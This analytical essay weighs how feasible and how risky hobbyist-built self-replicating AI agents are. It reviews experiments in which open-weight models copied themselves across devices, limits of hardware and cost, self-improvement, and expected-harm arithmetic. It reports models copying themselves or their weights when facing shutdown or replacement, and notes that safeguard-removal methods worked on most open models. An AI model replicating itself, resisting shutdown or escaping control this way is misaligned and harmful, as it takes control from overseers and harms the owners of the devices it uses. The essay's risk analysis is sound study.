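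A refusal from an open-weight model is only a small obstacle, because the hobbyist can choose another model or alter this one. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that in EquiStamp's work with the non-profit FAR.AI, practically any published strategy for removing a model's safeguards worked. He knows of no robust way to prevent an open-weight model from acting as a worm.

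Developers are now less likely to hold back a model because it can replicate itself. Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer lists it as a threshold for them. OpenAI moved it into a research category that does not delay a release. Neither policy covers Qwen or GLM, which other companies develop.

There is some evidence of models trying to copy themselves without a direct order. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a model working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down and copied itself to another machine. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models attempted replication under operational pressure, and another in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after being told they would be replaced. The AI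 Security Institute, however, says there is not yet evidence of models attempting replication spontaneously. These findings are probably compatible, because the researchers built situations in which copying was an obvious way to continue a task, which is different from a model copying itself unprompted in ordinary use.

Experts who commented on Palisade's results in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about AI acting on its own. A hobbyist doesn't fit neatly into either category, because they might tell an agent to copy itself as an experiment and expect to stop it later. In the international chain, each copy received the original instruction along with the weights. An agent like that could keep spreading after its maker had changed their mind, even if the model had no tendency to preserve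 itself.

### Too large for the devices it could reach

Data-centre chips are scarce and their owners usually watch them closely, whereas Mirai spread through cheap devices that hardly anyone looked after. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked whether a language model could do something similar. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* explains that they chose household devices because these are typically poorly secured.

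Zhou and Freeman separately tested the step of getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types of machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, these ranged from small Nvidia boards and Apple computers to data-centre chips. Mirai's creators had to do some work by hand for every new type of chip. A replicator that could do this work itself could also spread to machines its maker had not planned for.

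They also tested a simplified form of the full sequence on a network of eight simulated Android devices in Google's data centres, each accessible without a login. An agent had to move from one device to the next and start a language model on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but did not make meaningful use of this option.

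GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, was too large to fit on the simulated devices. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each device, so the experiment never copied GLM-5.2 itself. There is also little reason to think the installed models could have taken over from it. Llama 3.1 8B failed in Pan's experiment, where the smallest of the 32 models to succeed had 14 billion parameters, even though that test didn't require finding a way into a device.

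The table lists the memory each model's weights take up at four bits per weight, and the smallest number of devices whose combined memory could hold them. The TV boxes in Anthropic's experiments each cost about $55 and had four gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Memory for weights | TV boxes needed | RTX 5090 cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.5 GB | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma4-26B | 13 GB | 4 | 1 |
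| Qwen3.6-27B | 13.5 GB | 4 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 372 GB | 93 | 12 |

These are minimums, because a device needs memory for other things too. In practice, Zhou and Freeman spread Gemma4-26B over 15 TV boxes. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 400-token paragraph would take about 17 minutes.

At that speed, Anthropic estimates that Gemma4-26B would need 71 to 150 hours to get a model running on new devices, and Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours. An ordinary worm can start working within seconds of arriving. If every attempt succeeded and no copy failed, a replicator that took 71 hours to make each copy would need a month to grow from one copy to about 1,000. Mirai, doubling every 76 minutes, could do that in about 13 hours.

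Such a slow replicator also has to survive long enough to reproduce, which is harder when one copy depends on many devices. Suppose each of the 15 boxes has a 5% chance per day of somebody unplugging or restarting it, and the loss of any one box stops the model. The chance of getting through three days would be

0.95^(15 × 3) ≈ 10%

The 5% is an assumption, and a better design could include spare boxes, but then each copy would need more devices. Moving the weights and passing intermediate results between boxes would also create a lot of network traffic, which Tom's Hardware expects would make the activity very easy to detect. Anthropic points out that a replicator would not need to put a model on every machine it reached. Putting it on only some machines would reduce the burden, but the others would then depend on them.

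The gap is much narrower for better hardware. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a third of Palisade's attempts, and at four bits per weight it would fit on one good home graphics card. Palisade ran it on an 80-gigabyte chip, so nobody has shown that the compressed version would do as well. Still, TV boxes are the least suitable machines for this kind of replicator, and a hobbyist who worried only about them would overlook gaming computers. Those are fewer and more varied, and their owners are likely to notice when the graphics card is busy, but a single one could hold the compressed model.

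Qwen3.6-27B completed Palisade's sequence, although Zhou and Freeman say that models of up to 30 billion parameters make mistakes when putting the steps together. Both results can be right because the tests were different. Palisade divided the work between two agents, so that neither had to keep track of everything, and counted a single copy as a success. Anthropic's network had eight devices. A model that succeeded a third of the time on each device, with one attempt at each, would get through all eight about once in 6,600 trials.

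### The end-of-2026 projection

Zhou and Freeman expect a model with about 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. According to Tom's Hardware, the projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one measure of general capability. The projection assumes that a small model with GLM-5.2's general capability could also do what GLM-5.2 did on the simulated network.

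Pan's results give some support to this assumption. Of the 32 models tested, only those that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a general test of language models, copied themselves. But a high general score may not be enough. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both leading models released in November 2025, yet in Palisade's test GPT-5.1 failed all 85 attempts while Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 6 of 37. A small model could reach the required score and still be bad at copying itself, or become good at it sooner than the index suggests.

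The pace is plausible. In Palisade's study, a 27-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.4, which had come out only two months before, although with 48 and 36 attempts the true success rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points. The eight-step calculation is also a reason not to be too reassured by the failures of today's small models, since they may be close to the point where a modest improvement makes a large difference.

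Even if progress matches the projection to the month, it would close only part of the gap. Each copy of a 30-billion-parameter model would still need several TV boxes to hold it and days to set up, and not every real device would have a way in. Zhou and Freeman themselves expect a doubling time of days. But a hobbyist could then run the whole system on a home graphics card, with no large model directing it from elsewhere.

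### Agents that copy only their text files

An agent can avoid the size problem by not copying the model, as TJF.lol's script did. A more elaborate version would consist of a harness, instructions and notes, all stored as text. To reproduce, it would copy these files to another computer and start the harness there. The files might take up less than a megabyte, and almost any computer could run the harness, because the model would run on its provider's computers.

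An agent that rents a commercial model and copies only its own instructions and notes could use a much more capable model than any it could carry. Unlike exact copies of weights, it could also evolve, because its offspring would inherit any changes it made to those files. It could change only so much, though, because it can't usefully retrain the rented model, and a model's training keeps its behavior within a fairly narrow range whatever instructions and notes it is given.

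Pan and colleagues left text-only agents out of their study because the copies would not be independent. Such an agent must send a request for every decision to a company, which can read the request and refuse it. If OpenAI switched off the model's server, the original and all its copies would stop working at the same time. Mirai, by contrast, survived the arrest of its creators, and the weight-carrying replicator that Zhou and Freeman describe has no central point where anyone could shut it off.

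The company would have to notice the agent before cutting it off. A few copies using separate accounts might look much like ordinary customers, especially if they did nothing obviously harmful. A hobbyist also doesn't have to depend on one company, because anyone with enough hardware may offer an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 to customers. If the agent could use any of several providers, all of them would have to recognize it to cut it off.

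Money is a more dependable limit. Suppose a hobbyist puts $300 into an account, each copy costs a dollar a day to run, and the number of copies starts at one and doubles daily. The copies will cost $255 over the first eight days and another $256 on the ninth, so the money runs out that day unless the hobbyist adds more or the copies find money of their own. To keep growing after that, each copy would have to bring in enough, on average, to cover its own costs and pay for more than one successor.

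Air and colleagues credit METR, an organization that tests AI models, with defining rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a separate kind of threat. RepliBench suggests that such an agent could rent a computer without much difficulty if it could pay, but earning the money may be harder. Palisade's longest chain lasted less than three hours, too short to show whether a copy could support itself for months. An agent that ran out of money or was cut off by all its providers could switch to a downloaded model, but it would then need a machine large enough to hold one.

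## How quickly a weak replicator could become capable

The open-weight models that fit on cheap devices are not yet good at copying themselves, and the ones that are good at it need expensive hardware. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to copy itself to new hardware from its ability to improve itself. A replicator that only made exact copies would never become more capable. To do so, a weak replicator could use the machines it had taken over to train a better model, improve itself, or switch to a better model that somebody else had trained. The longer this took, the more time people would have to find and remove the weak version.

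### What two million cheap devices amount to

Zhou and Freeman estimated how much computing power a very successful replicator would have. They assumed a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak. If every 15 devices in the fleet ran one copy of Gemma4-26B at 0.39 tokens a second, as the 15 TV boxes in their experiment did, the totals would be

2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000 copies

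133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second

Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that a fleet of two million boxes would have roughly the output of 40 H100s. The Czech site volny.centrum.cz gives 40 as the maximum. At about $30,000 each, 40 H100s would cost $1.2 million, while the boxes, at $55 each, would cost $110 million. The Czech site also says that Anthropic compares such a replicator to simple organisms or a swarm of fruit flies.

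Even 40 is probably too high, because the 15 boxes in the experiment shared a local network. Few households are likely to own 15 such boxes, so a real copy would probably be spread across several homes. If the calculation for each token passed through 15 homes in turn, and each hop took a twentieth of a second, the time per token would rise by 0.75 seconds from 2.6 seconds, and the speed would fall to 0.30 tokens a second. It would fall further if the boxes had to exchange results more than once per token.

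Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take agents about 6,300 years of work, even at the fastest set-up time of 28 hours per device. But the agents would share that work, and their number would keep growing. If each copy took 71 hours to make another, a single copy would need 17 doublings, or about 50 days, to become 133,000. This assumes that no copy ever fails, which is very generous to the replicator.

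### Could the fleet train a better model?

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second of the 16-bit kind common in training, and a real training run might sustain 40% of that. In a year, 40 of them in one building could perform

40 × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP

That equals about 160 home graphics cards running for a year, or roughly a fortieth of the computing that went into GPT-4. It would be enough to pre-train Qwen3-0.6B about four times, but pre-training Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download, would take the same cards 14 years.

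The TV boxes would do far worse than this, because the figure of 40 H100s compares how fast the two systems produce text, and neither does much arithmetic while producing it. Gemma4-26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about four billion. By the rule of thumb for inference, the whole fleet would perform

52,000 × 2 × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second

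One H100 or four home graphics cards can sustain that in training. The boxes' processors can do more, but they probably spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Training would make them wait longer. A training program stores several numbers for each weight, typically about 16 bytes in all, so a 26-billion-parameter model needs around 416 gigabytes. That would take 104 boxes with four gigabytes each, and volny.centrum.cz reports that some of the boxes had only one. If each box again has a 5% chance per day of dropping out, a group of 104 would lose one about every five hours.

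The groups would also have to combine their corrections to the weights after every step. Each box's share would be about half a gigabyte, which takes more than three minutes to send over a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second. A run of 100,000 steps would spend nearly eight months on uploads alone. Training methods designed for slow connections exchange corrections much less often, so slow uploads wouldn't by themselves rule out training, but these methods don't make up for the boxes' lack of computing power.

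### Why many weak copies do not make a strong one

If the fleet can't train a better model, it might still get more out of the copies it already has. A single cheap device can't do much alone. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a one-billion-parameter model on a home computer with four gigabytes of memory. Saxton gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was one informal test, but it gives some idea of what a model on one small device can do.

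Extra copies help with some problems and hardly at all with others. If each of *n* copies has an independent chance *p* of solving a problem, then

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, a fleet of 133,000 copies is almost certain to solve it, and about 13 copies should succeed on average. But if the problem has ten steps, each copy gets a step right one time in ten, and nobody can tell until the end whether the steps were right, then each copy's chance falls to 10⁻¹⁰ and the fleet's to about one in 75,000. These calculations assume that the copies fail independently. If they all lack the same knowledge needed to solve the problem, none of them can succeed, and adding copies does not help.

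A good reply is that a swarm can search in parallel and share what it finds. If the copies can check each step as they go, one soon gets the first step right, the rest start from there, and the ten steps take about 100 attempts in total. Avida's populations reached their hardest function in much the same way, by building on simpler functions that had already earned them rewards.

Strong models can do this well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic gave each copy a sandbox, a forum for sharing findings, storage for its code, and access to a server that scored its ideas. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The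 agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

A fleet of TV boxes would have trouble repeating this. The nine copies were of a leading commercial model, and people had chosen the problem and built the scoring system, yet the result still did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Copies on TV boxes would also be slow. At 0.39 tokens a second, a copy writes about 34,000 tokens a day and needs a month to write a million. A hundred thousand copies can try a hundred thousand ideas in that month, but they can't finish one long chain of reasoning any sooner.

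A weak swarm is best suited to tasks that allow many short attempts and have an obvious sign of success. Finding another machine to copy itself to is one of these tasks, so extra copies are likely to increase a replicator's spread more than its intelligence.

### What a copy would have to earn

A replicator could also pay for better computers instead of taking over poor ones. The reproduction number then depends on profit.

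R = (daily earnings − daily costs) × days a copy lasts ÷ cost of starting a successor

Suppose a copy rents a data-centre chip for $3 an hour, or $72 a day, and lasts 30 days. Each successor needs one day's rent before it earns anything. If the copy earns $74 a day, R, the average number of successors each copy can fund, is 0.83 and the line dies out. At $75 a day, R is 1.25 and the line grows. A replicator could therefore spread by reliably making a small profit, even if it wasn't good at business.

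Small, reliable profits are hard to find when anyone else can rent the same chip and run the same model. A company that serves many customers at once also gets many more tokens out of each chip. Zhou and Freeman's comparison implies about 1,300 tokens a second per H100. At $3 an hour, that is 64 cents per million tokens. A copy working alone on one task might get 100 tokens a second, at a cost of more than $8 per million. It could close most of this gap by working on a dozen or more tasks at once, but it would have to find a dozen customers.

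Lawful businesses have other advantages, because they can use the best commercial models, open bank accounts and sue customers who don't pay. A replicator's earnings depend on how its model compares with those its competitors use, so falling computing costs don't help it much if they fall for everyone. A model that could have earned a lot in 2023 would earn very little now, because customers can get something better for less.

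Stolen hardware costs the replicator nothing, and fraud and theft would let it earn money in ways that lawful competitors don't. But stolen TV boxes produce almost nothing to sell. If the fleet's output is worth the rental price of 40 H100s, it comes to about $2,900 a day, or two cents per copy. Criminals already use such boxes in ways that require no language model. According to Volny.centrum.cz, millions of them relay other people's internet traffic without their owners' knowledge.

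Competition among replicators may not favor intelligence. The Substack writer alexwasburne, who has a doctorate in theoretical biology, applies the ecologist David Tilman's rule for species that need the same limited resource. The species that can still reproduce when the resource is scarcest wins, because it uses up what the others need. For similar reasons, alexwasburne expects AI models to become smaller and more specialized.

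When replicators compete for the same machines, the one with the higher starting R (the average number of new copies each copy makes over its lifetime) wins. A replicator that starts with an R of 5 stops growing when only a fifth of the machines are free. One that starts with an R of 10 keeps growing until only a tenth are free, and by then the first is shrinking. Small models have an advantage because they copy faster and fit on more machines than large ones. A larger, more intelligent replicator would win only if its intelligence raised R enough to make up for its size, which it might do by making the copies harder to find, for instance.

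### An equation for self-improvement

More machines and more money would help most if the replicator could turn them into a better version of itself. Yudkowsky analyzed this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as a kind of reinvestment, in which an AI uses its intelligence to increase its intelligence. The important quantity is the return on that investment. A simple equation for it is

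dI/dt = c·Iᵏ

where *I* is the system's ability, dI/dt is how fast that ability grows, and *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent *k* determines how much an increase in ability speeds up the next increase. Doubling *I* multiplies the rate of improvement by 2ᵏ. If *k* is below 1, ability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *k* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. If *k* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date.

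The table shows how many months it takes to reach various levels from a starting ability of 1, with *c* at 0.1 per month.

| Ability reached | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | 8 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 43 months | 23 months | 9 months |
| 1,000 times | 613 months | 69 months | 9.99 months |

The three cases look similar at first, so early progress is poor evidence about which one applies. The last column reaches infinity at ten months, which is impossible, so some limit that the equation leaves out would have to slow growth before then.

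For a hobbyist, *c* matters just as much as *k*, though people usually argue about *k*. Dividing *c* by 1,000 makes every time in the table 1,000 times longer. With *k* at 2, the explosion would then come after 833 years instead of ten months. A replicator on one graphics card could in principle undergo runaway improvement, but far too slowly for anyone to notice.

Ability also has no agreed unit, and the value of *k* depends on the scale used to measure it. The equation is useful for asking whether improvements make further improvements easier, but without measurements it can't predict when a weak replicator would become capable.

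### Improving the program around the model

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name, is a real system that modifies itself. It starts with one coding agent, a commercial language model and its harness. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, has it rewrite its own harness, and tests the new version on programming problems. If the new version still works, the system adds it to the archive. The archive keeps weaker agents too, so a later round can return to a version that looked unpromising.

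The agents' score on SWE-bench, a test that asks them to fix real bugs in real software, rose from 20% to 50% after they gave themselves better tools for editing files and ways of reviewing their own work. The researchers also ran a version in which the agent making the changes stayed the same throughout, and it did worse. Better coding agents were therefore better at improving coding agents, so *k* was above 0 in this experiment, but the result doesn't show that it was above 1.

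The language model stayed frozen throughout, which limits how far the process can go. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Suppose a job takes ten hours, five because the harness is clumsy and five because the model is slow to find the answer. A perfect harness would cut the time to five hours, but no harness could cut it further. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt, because it looks like an acceleration until the part that hasn't improved becomes the bottleneck.

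A hobbyist could build something like this, though one full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000. A replicator that improved its harness could easily pass the improvement on, since a harness is a small text file. But the Darwin Gödel Machine ran in a sandbox under human supervision, with tests that people had chosen. A replicator in the wild would have to find out what worked by trying it, and a bad change could end its lineage.

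### Notes for the next generation

Zhou and Freeman tested a simpler method, letting each generation leave written notes for the next. The task was to get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 45% of the time without notes and between 61% and 84% with them, according to volny.centrum.cz. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate reached 84% by the fifth generation. It compares the process to Lamarck's theory of evolution, because the offspring inherited what their predecessors had learned.

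This is a large improvement for a model small enough to run on a home graphics card, and it required no training, so the model's weights were identical in every generation. Using notes also avoids the trouble that Hintze's replicators had with random changes to their weights, because a bad note is much less likely than a bad weight change to break a copy completely. Notes are also short, so one copy could share them with thousands of others.

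But this gain is limited. If setting up the model is one step in making a copy, raising that step's success rate from 45% to 84% nearly doubles the number of successful copies, other things being equal. Perfect notes would raise the rate to 100%, which is 2.2 times the original and the most that step can improve. The experiment also doesn't show that notes help with problems unlike the ones they describe, and reading how to install software on a TV box doesn't make a copy any better at mathematics.

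Notes could help more if a large population kept adding to them for years. People became far more capable over the last few thousand years without their brains evolving much, largely because they could write things down and build on what others had learned. This is a reason not to assume that a frozen model's ability is fixed. But learning also changes people's brains throughout their lives, whereas a frozen model has to reread its notes each time and can take in only a limited amount. Five generations of one small model are too few to show how far such learning could go.

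### Automated research on one graphics card

To get past the limit of a frozen model, the replicator would have to improve the model itself. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent run experiments on a single graphics card. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the result is better. It can run about 100 of these experiments overnight.

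A hobbyist can run this at home. The agent doing the research is a large model that somebody else trained, and the model it improves is tiny. Although this looks much like AI improving AI, the loop is not closed, because the tiny model can't take over the research, however good it becomes in a night. Closing the loop would require training a model about as capable as the agent, which would take the centuries of computing that the hobbyist avoided by downloading one.

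AI agents have become very good at speeding up AI training code. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

Even a 52-fold speedup wouldn't let a hobbyist train a leading model. Repeating Grok-3's training on one card would still take 2,800 years instead of 146,000. The hobbyist couldn't expect that much of a speedup from better code anyway, because the 146,000-year estimate already assumes code that uses nearly half of the card's peak rate, so improving it could at most roughly double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues likewise note that code running at 50% efficiency can improve only by a factor of two. A larger speedup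 would have to come from training methods that need less arithmetic.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Those methods are improving, and AI now helps to improve them. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or more computing. Their answer depends on elasticities, which are the percentage changes in one thing that follow from a 1% change in another.

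In the basic model, better training methods change how hard it is to discover further methods, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. The combined effect plays the same role as *k*.

k = direct effect of methods on discovery + (effect of methods on AI ability × effect of AI ability on discovery)

Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in methods directly speeds up discovery by 0.2%. It also raises AI ability by 0.5%, and each 1% rise in AI ability speeds up discovery by 0.8%. The total effect is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Because this is below 1, progress slows down unless somebody adds researchers or computers. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, because the easier discoveries come first. Any acceleration would therefore have to come mostly from the AI's contribution.

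To get real numbers, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure of general ability that Zhou and Freeman used for their projection. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They call this calculation rough and cite ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

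The estimate describes companies with large research staffs and enormous amounts of computing, and a hobbyist's replicator would be worse off in nearly every respect. Cunningham and colleagues list human researchers, data, and computing for experiments, training and inference as possible bottlenecks. They cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest went into experiments. Even if a replicator could pay to train a good model once, it would still lack most of the resources needed to work out how to train it.

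Anthropic is more inclined than Cunningham and colleagues to expect acceleration. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is now very good at this. People still choose the research problems, and Anthropic says that fully autonomous self-improvement has not happened and is not inevitable. But if research mostly consists of running many experiments quickly, as Anthropic argues, whoever has the most computing power gains the most from automating it. Large companies would then improve faster, leaving a home replicator further behind.

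Companies benefit from another kind of feedback that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing, which produces better AI. The replicator's equivalent of that revenue is the small profit per copy in the earlier example, which it would have to earn in competition with those companies.

### Switching to a better model

A replicator could benefit from other people's research without doing any itself. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. The hobbyist could write an instruction into the replicator's harness in advance to look for newer models, test them and adopt one that did better. Following that instruction would take much less intelligence than inventing a training method.

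A newer model can even be smaller than the one it replaces. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself more reliably than the older Qwen3.5-122B. A replicator that switched from the older model to the newer one would need less than a quarter of the memory.

The four-month lag applies to the best open-weight models, which are usually too big to run on a home graphics card. Zhou and Freeman's year-end projection implies that small models trail GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, by roughly another six months. If both estimates hold, a replicator running on one good home card would be about ten months behind the best commercial models.

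Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. A replicator ten months behind the leading commercial models would be two and a half doublings behind, so when those models could do tasks that take a person 12 hours, it could do tasks that take about two. It would stay behind, but its ability would also double every four months for as long as the trend continued and developers kept publishing weights.

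The six-month figure is the weaker part of this estimate. The Dispute Index notes that Zhou and Freeman themselves call the year-end date rough. It also reports criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, who says their experiments were designed to succeed and showed no self-replication. That criticism matters more for how soon a small model will copy itself across real devices than for whether small models will keep improving.

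Switching models also carries risks for the replicator. The new model might refuse to continue, as Qwen3.5-122B did in most of Palisade's runs. It might also interpret the old instructions differently, so a careful replicator would keep the old version until the new one had made a working copy. The people trying to remove the replicator can download the same model, or run a larger one on better hardware. So although each switch would make the replicator better at writing programs or navigating unfamiliar devices, its advantage over defenders might not grow.

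### How much a home computer can hold

A computer can run a model that is too large to fit in its memory. *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (Willison, 2026) describes how Dan Woods ran a model with 397 billion parameters on a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory. Even compressed, the model took up 120 gigabytes. It was a mixture-of-experts model, so Woods could keep most of the weights on the laptop's disk and load only those needed for each token. The laptop produced at least 5.5 tokens a second, about 14 times as many as the 15 TV boxes produced with a much smaller model.

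GLM-5.2 is about 372 gigabytes, so it would fit on an ordinary one-terabyte disk. Nobody seems to have shown that a home computer can run it from disk at a useful speed, and it would probably be slower than Woods's model. But a hobbyist who is willing to wait may soon be able to run models that would otherwise need a dozen graphics cards.

Running one slow copy at home is much easier than spreading many of them. At 100 million bits a second, 372 gigabytes takes more than eight hours to send, compared with 20 minutes for a 15-gigabyte model. The receiving computer would also need that much free space on a fast disk, and its owner might notice the missing space and the constant activity. A replicator could gain ability sooner by moving to a large model, but it could no longer spread to most of the machines it might otherwise have reached. If Zhou and Freeman's projection is right, it could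 instead stay small and get the same ability about six months later.

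## Why estimates of the danger differ

A hobbyist's replicator could become more capable just by switching to each better small model that somebody publishes. Nobody counts such projects or records how often they go wrong, so any estimate of the danger rests partly on guesses. Two people can accept the same experimental results and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of a million. Writing out the estimate as a calculation shows which guess causes most of the difference.

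### A sum with two terms

Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. For one year of hobbyist projects,

expected harm = (projects × chance of release × chance of spread × harm per outbreak) + (projects × chance of catastrophe × harm of a catastrophe)

Release means that a copy gets out of the hobbyist's control, by accident or on purpose. The chance of spread is the chance that a released program keeps R above 1 long enough to cause a damaging outbreak. Catastrophe is a separate term because it would do so much harm that it can make up most of the total even if extremely unlikely.

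Suppose, for illustration, that hobbyists start 10,000 projects a year, that 1% of them end in a release, and that 1% of the released programs spread.

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 outbreak a year

One researcher's range for the cost of the Morris worm tops out at $10 million. If an outbreak cost that much, the average project would do $1,000 of damage to other people. That is a good reason for hobbyists to be careful, but little reason for alarm.

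Now suppose that each project also has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people.

10,000 × 10⁻⁹ × 8 × 10⁹ = 80,000 expected deaths a year

That is eight expected deaths per project, which makes the $10 million look trivial, but the estimate depends entirely on a made-up number.

| Chance of catastrophe per project | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 80 million |
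| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 |

Most people have no intuition for the difference between a billionth and a trillionth, but that difference determines whether the hobby is one of the world's worst problems or safer than many sports.

Experience can correct the estimate of how often outbreaks happen. If each of its three factors might be ten times too high or too low, the number of outbreaks could be anywhere from one in 1,000 years to 1,000 a year, but people would notice 1,000 a year. Experience helps much less with estimating the chance of a catastrophe. If *n* projects pass without one, the chance per project is probably below 3/*n*, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophes. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion projects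 without a catastrophe, or 300,000 years at 10,000 projects a year.

The history of ordinary worms doesn't show which estimate is right either. In the example, one project in 10,000 causes an outbreak, so a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per project means that roughly one outbreak in 100,000 ends in catastrophe. A thousand past outbreaks without a catastrophe would only show that the chance per outbreak is probably below one in 330. Those worms also could not learn, so their record may not apply to an AI that can.

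People who think the chance of catastrophe is negligible usually have an argument for it, such as that hobbyists lack the computing power, but the argument might be wrong. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that no home replicator could become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and thinks that if they are wrong, one project in a million would cause one. The overall chance per project is then 0.001 × 10⁻⁶, or one in a billion. A much lower estimate would require more confidence than most arguments about future technology deserve.

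This reasoning is flawed because it works for almost anything. Someone could assign a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe to brewing beer at home, and no experiment could refute that either. A better approach is to ask how much hobbyists add to the danger. If companies or criminals would cause the same catastrophe anyway, at about the same time, hobbyist projects make little difference, however large the total risk. Concern about hobbyists is therefore justified only if there is some reason to think they would do something nobody else would, or do it sooner.

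### Many builders, and no one to stop them

One reason hobbyists might be dangerous is that there could be many of them. In the forum post *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal considers a future in which a great many people can build dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone can build a safe version. Bergal thinks this is especially likely if safe AGI is much harder to build, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, if individuals' computing power grows quickly, and if organizations are bad at keeping their methods secret.

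A commenter on the post suggests that perhaps one in 100 of those able to build unsafe AGI would do so, in which case it would arrive when about 100 people or groups were able to. The chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 10,000 hobbyists, a chance of one in 10,000 each gives the same 63%, so the group can be unsafe even if the typical hobbyist is very careful. Another commenter thinks one in 100 is too optimistic, having met two people for whom building AGI was an important goal. One thought it morally good for AGI to make the universe more complex, and the other was prepared to "walk over bodies" to build it. The commenter admits the two were probably not representative, and thinks accidents are more likely than strange motives.

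Most hobbyists also work without any review. Rabin complained that Morris should have tried his worm on a simulator first, and a colleague might have told him so before he released it. Hobbyists have less reason to be careful than the possible damage would justify, because strangers would suffer most of it. If an experiment goes badly, they can't recall the copies, and other people may already be running the code, as happened with Mirai.

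The remaining argument for concern is that all this gets easier with time. Yudkowsky once joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Taken literally, that is fairly slow, at 20 points in 30 years. Nobody can measure that drop, but the amount of computing needed to train a model of a given ability is measurable and has been falling much faster.

### How soon could a hobbyist train GPT-4?

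Training GPT-4 took about as much computing as one home graphics card could do in 6,700 years. If better methods make training *g* times as efficient every year, the wait until the job fits into a single year on one card is

years to wait = log(6,700) ÷ log(*g*)

| Gain in efficiency per year | Wait for GPT-4 | Wait for Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 years | 11 years |
| 6 times | 5 years | 7 years |
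| 16 times | 3 years | 4 years |
| 60 times | 2 years | 3 years |

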